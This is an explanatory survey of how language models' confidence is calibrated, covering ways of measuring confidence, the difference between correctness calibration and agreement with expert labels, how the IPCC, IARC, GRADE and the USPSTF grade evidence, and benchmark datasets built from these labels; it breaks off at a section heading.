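# Confidence calibration of language models across scientific and public health domains

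## What does it mean for a language model's confidence to be calibrated?

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's confidence matches how often the forecaster is right. A weather service is well calibrated if rain falls on about 70% of the days for which it gave a 70% chance of rain. The same test applies to a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to generate text, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The model answers questions, each answer comes with a number expressing the model's confidence in it, and a grader checks the answers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which about 80 should be correct if the model is calibrated. The model is overconfident at that level if only 60 are correct, and underconfident if 95 are.

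Their formal definition needs three symbols. Let Ŷ be the model's answer, Y the correct answer and P̂ the model's confidence. Perfect calibration then means that

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

A language model's confidence is calibrated if, for every value of p, a share p of the answers it gives with confidence p are correct. No real system meets this condition exactly, and no finite test could confirm it, since confidence can take any value between 0 and 1. Researchers therefore sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy.

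A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always reports a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for every answer, so it doesn't help identify the wrong 30%. Because calibration is a property of a set of answers, users also need confidence to be higher on the right answers than on the wrong ones. If two models are each right 90% of the time, one that reports low confidence on its errors is much more useful than one that reports the same confidence on every answer.

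Developers rarely report how well calibrated their models are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results in each but no calibration figures. They offer the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. Most knowledge about the calibration of current models therefore comes from outside researchers, who are limited to what the companies let them see.

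### Three ways to obtain a confidence

The oldest method calculates confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in its answer. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Because this product shrinks as an answer gets longer, researchers often use the geometric mean instead. For example, two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 have a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.6.

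*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, reported that larger models' probabilities of this kind were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in the right format. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, citing OpenAI's report on GPT-4, note that the later training that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant tends to hurt calibration even where it improves accuracy.

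A second method estimates confidence from agreement among repeated samples. The researcher asks the model the same question, say, ten times with some randomness turned on. If eight of the ten answers agree, the confidence is 0.8. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) states that a confident model should give stable answers, but that consistency does not guarantee correctness. A model that has learned a popular misconception can repeat it in all ten answers. The method also takes more computation, because the model must answer each question once per sample.

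The third method is to ask the model how confident it is. Confidence that a model states in its output is called verbalized confidence, and *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) divides it into a numeric form, where the model reports a probability or score, and a linguistic form, which researchers infer from hedges and similar wording. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, simply ask for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, have the model choose one of ten bins, from "Almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0).

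It is easy to ask a model how confident it is, but this verbalized confidence tends to be too high. On a set of trivia questions, one of the models that Yoon and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, chose one of the top two confidence bins for more than 80% of its answers, while its accuracy was about 72%. A bad calibration score for verbalized confidence is also hard to interpret, because it doesn't show whether the model lacks a usable signal of its own uncertainty or has one that it fails to put into words.

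Different methods of measuring confidence give different readings, and even a single method can give different readings for the same answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question-answering datasets. They held every answer and its verbalized confidence fixed, and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they read off its token probability. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. This change also reversed which signal was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Verbalized confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one 70% of the time on average, while the token score did so 57% of the time with the bare question and 76% with the full prompt. A claim that one signal is better calibrated than the other therefore means little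 unless the researchers explain how they measured each.

When a company offers a model only through its own interface, the company largely determines how researchers can measure the model's confidence. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026), OpenAI has deprecated token probabilities for its reasoning models, Anthropic has never exposed them, and Google disabled them on the Gemini 3 series. The study could not test the three companies' current models with any of its 13 methods that depend on a model's internal quantities. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page, the company's interface for developers used to OpenAI's tools ignores requests for token probabilities and allows only one answer per request, so collecting ten samples takes ten requests.

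Repeated sampling is still possible under these conditions, but it takes several requests per question. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) takes a newer approach that is also possible here, training a separate model to predict whether another model's response is correct without access to that model's internals. Studies of closed models mostly use verbalized confidence, mainly because it needs only one request and no special access. A better reason to use it is that a patient who asks a chatbot about a drug sees only the words on the screen and will act on the confidence they express.

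### Two things that go by the name of calibration

Correctness calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence in its answers and the share of those answers that are correct. The weather forecast and the 100 predictions at 0.8 are both examples of this. Agreement with expert confidence is the match between the confidence level a model gives a claim and the level an expert body gave it. Researchers call both calibration, but a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

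The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, attaches confidence levels to many of its conclusions. Its latest full assessment assigns low confidence to long-term trends in how often tropical cyclones occur. Suppose a user asks a model whether the assessment discusses these trends, and the model says yes, with 95% confidence. The answer is correct and the confidence is reasonable. But if the user then asks how sure the scientists are about the trends and the model says "high confidence", it overstates their certainty by two levels.

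Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) tested models on the second question in *ClimateX*. They collected 8,094 IPCC statements with their confidence labels, set 300 aside for testing, and showed models the statements without the labels. They told the models that climate scientists had rated their confidence in each statement as low, medium, high or very high, and asked "What is their confidence level?" rather than whether the statement was true. With low scored as 0, medium as 1, high as 2 and very high as 3, OpenAI's GPT-4 gave the low-confidence statements an average of 1.06, or about medium, even after seeing one labelled example of each level.

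A model can be well calibrated in one of these senses and poorly calibrated in the other. GPT-4 picked the right label for 47% of the statements. If it had also reported 47% confidence in every label it picked, its correctness calibration on this test would have been perfect, even though it placed the low-confidence statements about one level too high. A model could also reproduce every IPCC label but report only 50% confidence in each, in which case it would agree completely with the experts but have poor correctness calibration.

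A model's confidence can be compared with its accuracy or with experts' confidence, and the usual definitions of calibration make the two easy to confuse. In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) describe a similar confusion in research on text classifiers. Some researchers read a model's probabilities as its chance of being right, while others read them as the share of human annotators who would choose each label. Calibration is often said to mean that an event with a 70% probability should occur 70% of the time, but Baan and colleagues observe that the "event" could be the model getting the answer right or a person choosing that label. If a classifier spreads its probability evenly over all the options, a reader cannot tell whether people find every option plausible or the model cannot distinguish between them. Expert confidence is a somewhat different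 case, since an IPCC label is one agreed grade and not a spread of individual votes, but it is still necessary to state which comparison is meant.

### Confidence without an answer key

Measuring correctness calibration requires a confidence for each answer and a judgement of whether that answer is correct. Correctness is easy to judge for trivia questions, school mathematics and multiple-choice exams, but not for much of science. Nobody can look up whether cyclone frequency has a long-term trend, or whether a chemical causes cancer in people when a handful of animal studies suggest it might. Instead, a panel of specialists has judged how strongly the available evidence supports such claims.

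*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) cites this absence of objective ground truth as one reason calibration is so difficult, and uses experts' confidence as the standard instead. This standard catches errors that an answer key would miss. If specialists consider a chemical a possible cause of cancer and a model says without qualification that it is one, the model has misled its user about the state of the evidence, even if later research shows that the chemical does cause cancer.

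Using expert confidence as the standard has weaknesses. The labels are only as good as the panel that assigned them, and Lacombe and colleagues acknowledge that the labels record a consensus at a given time, which new studies can shift. A model that read the evidence better than the panel did would lose points for it. A model could also match the experts' confidence when the experts themselves are poorly calibrated. These defects may be tolerable for a member of the public with a health question, who seldom has a better realistic alternative to expert judgement.

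### Reasoning models, and whether findings travel

Many of the strongest models since late 2024 have been reasoning models, and much of the recent work on calibration is about them. A chain of thought is the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. Older models produced one when prompted to. Developers trained reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, to write long ones by default, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed. Yoon and colleagues describe the typical content as "slow thinking", in which the model explores alternatives, checks results and backtracks. A thinking budget is the maximum number of tokens a model may spend on this stage. Google's documentation lists a range of 0 to 24,576 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where 0 turns thinking off, and notes that the model may overshoot or undershoot the budget. Anthropic's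 *Extended thinking* page describes a similar setting. Google now recommends coarse levels such as low, medium and high for its Gemini 3 models, and Anthropic calls manual budgets a legacy mode because its models now adjust their own thinking. Experiments that step through exact budgets therefore use a control that is already going out of use, but the effect they test, that of more reasoning on confidence, is still of interest.

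A chain of thought could plausibly raise or lower a model's stated confidence. A check partway through may reveal a reason for doubt and lower it, while a long series of supporting arguments may raise it without any new evidence. Yoon and colleagues found reasoning models better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 comparisons on trivia and exam questions. Mei and colleagues found that models became more overconfident as they reasoned more, also on questions with known answers. Lacombe and colleagues also reported growing overconfidence, but they measured it against expert labels for climate statements and cancer hazards.

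These studies differ in field, models and the sense of calibration they use, so anyone who wants to rely on them most needs to know whether findings in one field hold in another. Lacombe and colleagues raised this question about their own results, then turned from climate to 1,053 substances and exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) had classified by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer.

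Good calibration on trivia is weak evidence of good calibration on climate assessments or cancer classifications, which call for specialist expertise. Mei and colleagues found reasoning models well calibrated on tasks of retrieving knowledge but poorly calibrated on tasks that need such expertise. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* had reported an early sign of this problem. It trained models to predict whether they could answer a question, and the skill carried over only partly to new kinds of task, where the predictions were less well calibrated. There is still a decent argument that findings should apply across subjects, because if overconfidence comes from how developers train and score models, it should appear everywhere. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing whatever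 the subject.

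## How do scientific and health bodies grade their confidence in a claim?

Scientific and health bodies use similar-looking scales that run from weaker to stronger, but they rate different things. IPCC authors use confidence levels to rate how far a finding can be trusted, while IARC panels use cancer groups to rate the evidence that something can cause cancer at all. The US Preventive Services Task Force gives a screening test a grade that combines how much good the test does with how sure the panel is of that. We can tell whether a model agrees with experts only if we know what the experts meant by their label.

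### The IPCC: confidence and likelihood

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, ask each author team to rate the evidence for a finding and the agreement on it. Evidence can be limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Agreement can be low, medium or high. The team then combines the two ratings into one of five levels of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high. Confidence should rise with both evidence and agreement, but there is no formula for combining them, so two teams may give different levels to findings with the same ratings.

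Likelihood has a separate scale, whose terms stand for probability ranges. "Virtually certain" means 99–100%, "very likely" 90–100%, "likely" 66–100% and "about as likely as not" 33–66%, with matching terms for unlikely outcomes down to "exceptionally unlikely" at 0–1%. A coin toss shows why the IPCC needs both scales. Heads is about as likely as not, and anyone who has examined the coin can have very high confidence in that judgement. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge, and not to treat confidence as a probability, so "medium confidence" doesn't mean 50%. Authors should have high or very high confidence in a finding before they give its likelihood, and they don't have to state that confidence.

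"Very low confidence" almost never appears in the final reports, so Lacombe and colleagues left it out of ClimateX. They later attributed its absence to a lack of evidence, but the guidance suggests that editorial choice matters at least as much. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, report authors should give those two ratings and no confidence level. They should reserve "low" and "very low" for areas of major concern, and explain why they are presenting such a finding. They may also state overwhelmingly supported findings as facts, without a label. The labelled statements are therefore a selection from what climate scientists believe, which leaves out many of the weakest claims and some of the strongest.

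### IARC: evidence that something can cause cancer

In the Preamble to its evaluations, IARC (2019) defines a cancer hazard as an agent capable of causing cancer, and a cancer risk as the probability that cancer will occur at a given level of exposure. IARC's groups rate the strength of the evidence for a hazard, not risk. For example, tobacco smoking and processed meat are both in Group 1, although smoking causes far more cancer. The terms "probably" and "possibly" have no numerical meaning, but "probably" signifies stronger evidence.

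An expert panel rates three kinds of evidence: studies of cancer in people, studies of cancer in animals, and mechanistic evidence (how the agent might cause cancer, such as by damaging DNA). Human evidence is "sufficient" if it establishes a causal link. It is "limited" if a causal link is credible but the panel can't rule out chance, bias or confounding (the influence of some other factor). The panel then combines the three ratings to place the agent in a group. The table shows which combinations usually lead to each group under the 2019 rules, and how many agents IARC listed in each group in its online database in July 2026.

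| Group | Meaning | Usual basis | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient human evidence, or sufficient animal evidence plus strong mechanistic evidence from exposed people | 135 |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | Two of: limited human evidence, sufficient animal evidence, strong mechanistic evidence. At least one must involve exposed people or human cells | 98 |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | Only one of those three, or animal and mechanistic evidence with no support from exposed people or human cells | 329 |
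| 3 | Not classifiable | All other situations | 498 |

Two decisions from 2026 show how the rules work. According to IARC (2026), a panel in June placed butyl benzyl phthalate, a chemical that makes plastic flexible, in Group 2B. It found sufficient animal evidence and strong mechanistic evidence, but the human evidence was inadequate. Strong mechanistic evidence from human cells would normally have put the chemical in Group 2A. In November, 20 experts from 10 countries placed cannabis smoking in Group 2A, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Smoking weed is 'probably carcinogenic' to humans, WHO research agency says*. The human evidence was limited and concerned testicular cancer. Limited human evidence alone now leads to Group 2B, so the panel presumably also found supporting animal or mechanistic evidence.

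A Group 3 classification often means that there isn't enough evidence to judge whether an agent causes cancer. That is different from low confidence that the agent causes cancer, which is a judgement about the claim, so it is a mistake to read Group 3 as the bottom of the scale. IARC states that the classification is not a finding of safety, and that it often means an agent's potential to cause cancer is unknown and there are large gaps in research. The group can include agents with hardly any data, agents with inconclusive data, and agents that cause tumours in animals through a mechanism that doesn't operate in people. Almost half of all classified agents are in Group 3.

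Until 2019 there was also a Group 4, "probably not carcinogenic to humans". Its only member was caprolactam, which manufacturers use to make nylon. That classification rested on animal studies, and the evaluation published by IPCS INCHEM, a database of chemical safety documents, lists no data on cancer in people. *The IARC Monographs* (Samet, Chiu and colleagues, 2019) explains that IARC reviews an agent only if people are exposed to it and some evidence suggests that it causes cancer, so few candidates for Group 4 reach a panel. Showing that something poses no cancer hazard to anyone is also nearly impossible in practice. IARC therefore merged Group 4 into Group 3, where a panel can add a sentence to mark an agent as well studied and without evidence of carcinogenic activity. *An approximated one-quarter of IARC Group 3 (unclassifiable) chemicals fit more appropriately* (Smith and Perfetti,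 2019) argues from a random sample that about a quarter of the chemicals in Group 3 belonged in Group 4. If they are right, scientists know a fair amount about many of the substances labelled "not classifiable".

### Medicine: GRADE and the US task force

Most medical guideline bodies, including the World Health Organization, use the GRADE system (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Reviewers rate their certainty in an estimated effect as high, moderate, low or very low. High certainty means they are very confident the true effect lies close to the estimate, and very low certainty means the true effect is probably substantially different. They rate each outcome separately, so the same trials can give high certainty about a drug's side effects and low certainty about its benefits.

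The starting level depends on the type of study. Evidence from randomized trials, which assign people to treatments by chance, starts at high. Evidence from observational studies, which follow people who chose or happened to receive a treatment, traditionally starts at low. Reviewers can rate down for five reasons:

- risk of bias, meaning flaws in how researchers ran the studies
- inconsistency between the studies' results
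- indirectness, where the studies covered different people, treatments or outcomes from those in the claim
- imprecision, where the range of plausible effects is too wide
- publication bias, where studies with unwelcome results probably went unpublished

They can also raise the rating, mainly for observational evidence, if the effect is large, if it grows with the dose, or if known confounding would have hidden the effect rather than created it.

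Suppose five randomized trials have tested whether a daily supplement lowers the risk of hip fracture in people over 70. Because they are randomized, certainty starts at high. Many participants dropped out of most of the trials, so the reviewers lower the rating one level for risk of bias, to moderate. The trials gave similar results in the right age group, so the reviewers don't lower it for inconsistency or indirectness. Combined, the trials suggest a 15% reduction in fractures, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 30% reduction to a 3% increase, so the reviewers lower the rating again for imprecision, to low. They find no sign of missing studies, so the rating stays at low.

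The final rating is low certainty that the supplement reduces fractures by about 15%. This doesn't mean that the supplement fails or is unlikely to work. If the reviewers had started from well-run observational studies in which users had a third as many fractures as non-users, they could have raised the rating from low to moderate because the effect was large. Claims can therefore reach the same level by different routes, and readers can't tell which from the label alone.

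The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), which advises on screening and other preventive care, uses letters that combine certainty with the size of the net benefit (benefits minus harms). An A means high certainty that the net benefit is substantial. A B means high certainty that it is moderate, or moderate certainty that it is moderate to substantial. A C means at least moderate certainty that it is small. A D means at least moderate certainty that the service has no net benefit or that its harms outweigh its benefits, so the task force recommends against it. An I statement means the evidence is insufficient to judge the net benefit.

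In 2018 the task force gave PSA blood test screening for prostate cancer a C for men aged 55 to 69 and a D for men aged 70 and over. It had moderate certainty in both conclusions. The grades differ because it expected screening to have a small benefit for some of the younger men, but did not expect the benefits to outweigh the harms for the older men. Someone who read the grades as levels of confidence would wrongly conclude that the task force was less sure about the older group.

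### How good are the labels as a standard?

All four bodies rely on panels that reach a common position, which has advantages but also hides disagreement. An IARC panel meets for about eight days. Specialists in each kind of evidence draft their part, and the whole panel then agrees on which group to assign. IARC excludes experts with conflicts of interest from the evaluation. A seriously divided panel may publish the alternative views, but the assigned group doesn't show whether the panel was unanimous or split. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn IPCC authors that teams tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that members write down their own judgements before the discussion begins. They also warn that teams can anchor too heavily on earlier assessments. An IPCC label that stays the same from one report to the next could therefore reflect either stable evidence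 or anchoring.

IPCC authors also vary in how they apply the scale. In the 2007 assessment, before the current guidance, each of the three working groups favoured its own approach, and the third used no confidence levels. Practice has since become more uniform. Lacombe and colleagues cite an analysis by Scott Janzwood (2020) that found broad adoption of the confidence scale across chapters and reports. But when Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) surveyed IPCC authors from several disciplines for *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, they found that physical scientists knew the guidance better and followed it more often than the others. Respondents' confidence also depended more on the evidence than on the agreement, although the guidance gives neither priority.

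GRADE has the best data on whether two raters agree. Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence of quantitative evidence syntheses*, had 15 members of the GRADE working group and 10 students rate the evidence for 16 outcomes. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the reliability of a pair of raters was 0.72 for the members and 0.66 for the students. When the same people gave an overall impression without using GRADE, it was 0.27 and 0.31. The method helps, but these raters had just completed training exercises, and everyday reviewers may agree less. Agreement was also far from perfect even with GRADE, so a model that differs from a GRADE panel by one level may be doing no worse than a second panel would.

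IPCC and IARC labels have no comparable figure, because one team normally rates each finding or agent. Other agencies' assessments are the nearest thing to a second opinion on an IARC classification. In 2015 IARC placed the weedkiller glyphosate in Group 2A, and later that year the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard to humans. The two bodies didn't consider exactly the same studies, so their disagreement isn't a clean measure of reliability, but it shows that the answer to a test question can depend on which experts the test's designers choose.

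IARC also revised its rules in 2019, but the new rules apply only from Volume 124 of its evaluations onwards, and Samet and colleagues confirm that earlier classifications remain in force. An agent that reached Group 2A on limited human evidence alone under the 2006 rules is still in that group, while a new agent with the same evidence would normally go into 2B. A model that applied the current rules perfectly would therefore get some of the older labels wrong. The advisers behind the revision considered merging 2A and 2B because some critics found them hard to tell apart, but they kept both because the groups reflect distinctly different strengths of evidence.

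Evidence grades did little to predict which estimates would hold up in a 2016 study by Gartlehner, Dobrescu and colleagues, *The predictive validity of quality of evidence grades for the stability of effect estimates was low*. The researchers started with medical reviews whose evidence had ended up with a high grade, and prepared 160 sets of evidence of varying quality from them. Reviewers graded each set using a US version of GRADE, without knowing the later results, and the researchers checked whether its estimate matched the final one. The chance that a stable estimate had a better grade than an unstable one was about 56 to 58%, where guessing would give 50%. High-grade estimates were less stable than expected, and low-grade estimates were more stable than expected. The design probably makes low-grade estimates look more reliable than they usually are, because every claim in the study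 eventually gained strong support, whereas many weakly supported claims never do. Even so, the study gives little support for treating a grade as a forecast.

Randomized trials have also overturned many once-standard medical practices. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) uses 395 of them to distinguish the strength of the evidence for a claim from whether the claim is true. These cases can't show how often high-certainty findings fail, because the study graded most of them as high after the fact and didn't include a matching count of practices that held up.

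Cancer classifications have moved in both directions. IARC reports that 24 agents have newly entered Group 1 since its review of that group in 2008–2009, and that the evidence has strengthened for several agents now in 2A. Coffee moved down from 2B to Group 3 in 2016. These examples don't show what share of each group moved, so they don't settle whether the higher groups are more stable. Because classifications change, a model can lose points for repeating a label that was correct when its training data were collected.

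### Which scales line up?

IPCC confidence and GRADE certainty match each other most closely. Both rate how well the evidence supports a stated finding, and a low rating on either leaves the question open. But their levels correspond only in order. "Low" is a routine rating in GRADE, while IPCC authors are supposed to use it sparingly. GRADE also has no axis for agreement among experts.

IARC's Groups 1, 2A and 2B can be compared with these two scales if the claim is always "this agent can cause cancer in humans". Group 3, "not classifiable", doesn't fit. Lacombe and colleagues describe the five former groups as levels of confidence, with Group 3 between "possibly" and "probably not". That order would make a barely studied chemical a less likely carcinogen than a Group 2B one, which IARC's definition gives no basis for. Group 4, "probably not", expressed some confidence in the opposite claim,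 that the agent does not cause cancer.

The task force's letters can't be converted into levels of certainty. Tayebi Arasteh maps A, B and C to high, moderate and low, and both D and I to very low, to fit several sources on one four-level scale. But C and D both require at least moderate certainty. The study also labels claims for truth, and there it separates D from I, marking D claims as false and I claims as uncertain. The task force rates its certainty as high, moderate or low before it chooses a letter, and that rating would be a better counterpart to GRADE. An I statement is closer to IARC's Group 3.

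The IPCC's likelihood terms have no equivalent in the other scales because they express probabilities. In principle, researchers could test them for correctness calibration by counting how often outcomes rated "likely" came true. They can't do the same for "medium confidence" because the IPCC has never said how often such findings should be right.

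## How are expert confidence labels turned into tests for language models?

The simplest way to test agreement with expert confidence is to take a claim that experts have graded, remove the grade and ask a model to supply it. Whoever builds such a masked-label task must decide what counts as a claim, which grades to keep and whether the model may see the evidence. These choices differ considerably across five datasets from 2023 to 2026. Two of the datasets come from IPCC reports, one from IARC's list of classified agents and two from clinical research.

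### Climate statements

Lacombe and colleagues built ClimateX from the three main volumes of the IPCC's latest assessment, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and ways to limit it. A program split the text into sentences and kept those that ended with a confidence label in brackets, such as "(medium confidence)". This produced 8,094 statements, each with its label stored separately as the answer.

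The test set has 300 of these statements: 50 low, 100 medium, 100 high and 50 very high. Lacombe and colleagues drew them at random within each volume and confidence level, then read every one and clarified terms that made no sense outside their original paragraph. They describe this mix as representative of the whole collection, but in their 2025 study they had to over-sample low and very high statements from the other 7,794 to match it, so those two levels must be less common in the full collection than in the test set.

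The volume on limiting climate change supplies only 35 of the test set's statements, five of them low confidence and five very high. Five is far too few for statistically robust results, since a single answer changes the accuracy by 20 percentage points. Even with all 50 low-confidence statements, the margin of error can be about 14 points either way. According to the dataset's description on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, the minimum of five per level and volume was nonetheless meant to make results robust.

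Selecting sentences by their closing label is easy to reproduce, but it handles some sentences badly. One IPCC sentence puts the very likely range of equilibrium climate sensitivity (the eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubles) between 2°C, with high confidence, and 5°C, with medium confidence. ClimateX labels the whole sentence "medium", although that label belongs only to the upper limit. The words "high confidence" also remain in the middle of the sentence unless removed. Lacombe and colleagues used a program to remove such leftover labels from the training statements, but the public table still contains some, including this one. The method also misses findings that open with their label, such as "There is low confidence in long-term trends" in cyclone frequency.

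Lu (2025), in *Can Reasoning LLMs Synthesize Complex Climate Statements?*, used the same assessment but collected the evidence along with the conclusions. A program selected sections of at least three paragraphs whose last paragraph contained a phrase such as "in summary" or "to conclude". The last paragraph became the conclusion and the earlier ones the evidence. Lu used fixed rules instead of a language model, which might have distorted the text.

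Lu split conclusions that had several labels so that each finding kept its own. For example, a conclusion about aerosols in ice cores became a high-confidence finding about trends in northern mid-latitude pollution and a low-confidence finding about the rest of the world. Splitting also captures findings that open with "there is low confidence in". Lu then replaced each label with a placeholder. The surrounding words may still hint at the missing label, because authors seldom write "there is high confidence in" after a "but".

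Lu dropped the very low and very high levels because they had too few examples, which left 612 pairs, about 55% of them high. The evidence averages 1,654 tokens, about 27 times the length of a conclusion. It is the IPCC authors' own summary of the research, without the figures, so the input is an interpretation by the people who chose the label. Lu describes masking only the conclusions, so any hedges or labels in the evidence could indicate the answer.

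### Cancer agents and clinical questions

The IARC set is much simpler. Lacombe and colleagues took the 1,053 agents and exposures that IARC had classified since 1971 and asked models to predict the group of each. Each item is just a name, such as "processed meat", and the implied claim is that the agent can cause cancer in people. A name has no hedged wording to hint at the answer, but it also gives no evidence, so the model must recall either the research on the agent or the classification itself.

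Lacombe and colleagues report average confidence for this set on the same 0 to 3 scale that they use for ClimateX. They don't explain how IARC's groups map to that scale, or how many of the agents are in each group. The group sizes are probably close to the July 2026 counts given earlier, since that list has only seven more agents. With Group 4 gone, the most likely mapping is 0 for Group 3, 1 for Group 2B, 2 for Group 2A and 3 for Group 1.

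If that is the mapping, the average expert level is about 0.9, and every Group 3 agent scores 0. A model that called one of them "possibly carcinogenic" would count as overconfident by a full level, even though Group 3 isn't a rating of low confidence. Some of the overconfidence measured on this set could therefore come from the scale.

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave models the studies behind systematic reviews, which collect and weigh the research on a medical question. Their dataset, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 reviews by Cochrane, an international non-profit whose reviewers grade their evidence with GRADE. Polzak and colleagues started with 6,709 Cochrane publications and kept only reviews of at most 12 studies, all with an abstract available, so the dataset excludes the treatments with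 the largest bodies of evidence.

Three annotators with graduate training turned individual results into questions of the form "is this outcome higher, lower or the same with treatment A than with treatment B?" The possible answers are higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect and insufficient data. The annotators also checked that at least 75% of the statistical weight behind each result came from studies whose available text gave the relevant figures, so that the model would have enough information to answer. Each question took them about 20 minutes. The finished set includes 329 studies, 114 of them in full and the rest as abstracts.

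MedEvidence tests whether a model reaches the reviewers' finding, not whether it can predict their GRADE rating. The annotators recorded the rating, where the reviewers stated one, so that researchers could compare accuracy on stronger and weaker evidence. Two of the conversion rules discard information about confidence. "Reduces" and "may reduce" both become "lower", and the annotators excluded results where the reviewers found a difference but were very uncertain about it, even though these would have been some of the best tests of overconfidence.

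The answer "uncertain effect" preserves some of the information that the rules remove. One question is whether COVID-19 infections differed between schools that tested the contacts of cases daily and schools that sent them home for ten days. The only trial found no significant difference in symptomatic infections, but the reviewers called the effect on all infections uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the range of plausible effects was wide. To answer correctly, a model has to identify those weaknesses without being told about them.

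### One scale for six sources

Tayebi Arasteh used a program to assemble 45,134 clinical claims from six public sources, without manual curation, and put 20,611 of them on a four-level scale. The graded claims come from four of these sources. Two are expert panels, the USPSTF and the Community Preventive Services Task Force, which assesses public health programmes. The third is Trialstreamer, a database that automatically processes reports of randomized trials. The fourth is a catalogue of medical reversals, which are standard practices that a later trial overturned.

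| Grade | Trialstreamer | Reversals | Community task force | USPSTF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | 395 | 106 | 12 |
| Moderate | 4,970 | 0 | 68 | 35 |
| Low | 9,945 | 0 | 50 | 7 |
| Very low | 4,955 | 0 | 0 | 68 |

No expert graded the Trialstreamer claims, which make up 96% of the graded set. Their grades come from software estimates of how likely each trial was to have a low risk of bias. Tayebi Arasteh graded the top quarter of trials moderate, the middle half low and the bottom quarter very low. A label shows how a trial ranks against the others in the database, so it would change if the database did. The corpus may be useful for studying how models represent the quality of trials, but it is weak evidence about whether models agree with expert confidence.

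Source and grade are also badly confounded, as Tayebi Arasteh acknowledges. Over three-quarters of the high-grade claims are reversals, and almost all the very low-grade claims are from Trialstreamer. A program could therefore do well by recognising only the source. The sources are easy to tell apart by length, because a typical reversal has 130 words, a Trialstreamer claim 22 and a USPSTF claim nine.

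The mapping between frameworks is also inconsistent. "Insufficient evidence" from the community task force becomes "low" confidence, but from the USPSTF it becomes "very low". A strong recommendation against a programme becomes "high", while a USPSTF recommendation against a service becomes "very low".

Each reversal is supposed to state the old belief, with a high grade and the truth label "false". But the full example that Tayebi Arasteh prints says that lockable boxes for storing pesticides in rural Sri Lanka did not reduce poisonings, and calls this a reversal. This accurately describes the trial that overturned the old belief, so a model that correctly judged the text to be true would be marked wrong.

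### How the choices affect a score

The table compares the five sets. Its third column shows the majority-class baseline, the accuracy a model would get by always giving the most common label.

| Dataset | Evidence shown to the model | Majority-class baseline | Manual checks | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClimateX, 300 test sentences | None | 33% | Every test sentence | Open licence |
| IARC set, 1,053 names | None | About 47%, from the 2026 list | None described | Public |
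| Lu's 612 pairs | IPCC authors' summary | About 55% | None described | Public |
| MedEvidence, 284 questions | Abstracts or full studies | Not comparable, as the grade isn't the answer | Every question | Public |
| Clinical corpus, 20,611 graded claims | None | 49% in the test portion | None | Code only |

A test without evidence measures what a model has learned about a field, including any memory of the labels. This is close to how a chatbot answers a question without searching. A test with evidence measures whether the model can judge research it is given, which matters more for tools that help write reviews. A model could easily be good at one and poor at the other, so it makes little sense to average the two scores or rank models across the two tests.

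Accuracy also means little without the majority-class baseline. Tayebi Arasteh trained simple classifiers to read the grade from models' internal activations, and compared their median accuracy of 47% with the 25% expected from random guessing among four grades. But 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims are graded low, so always answering "low" would have scored 48.5%. A natural mix of grades shows how a model does on typical claims, while a balanced mix better shows whether it can tell weak claims from strong ones. Reporting results on both takes little extra work.

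### Four recurring hazards

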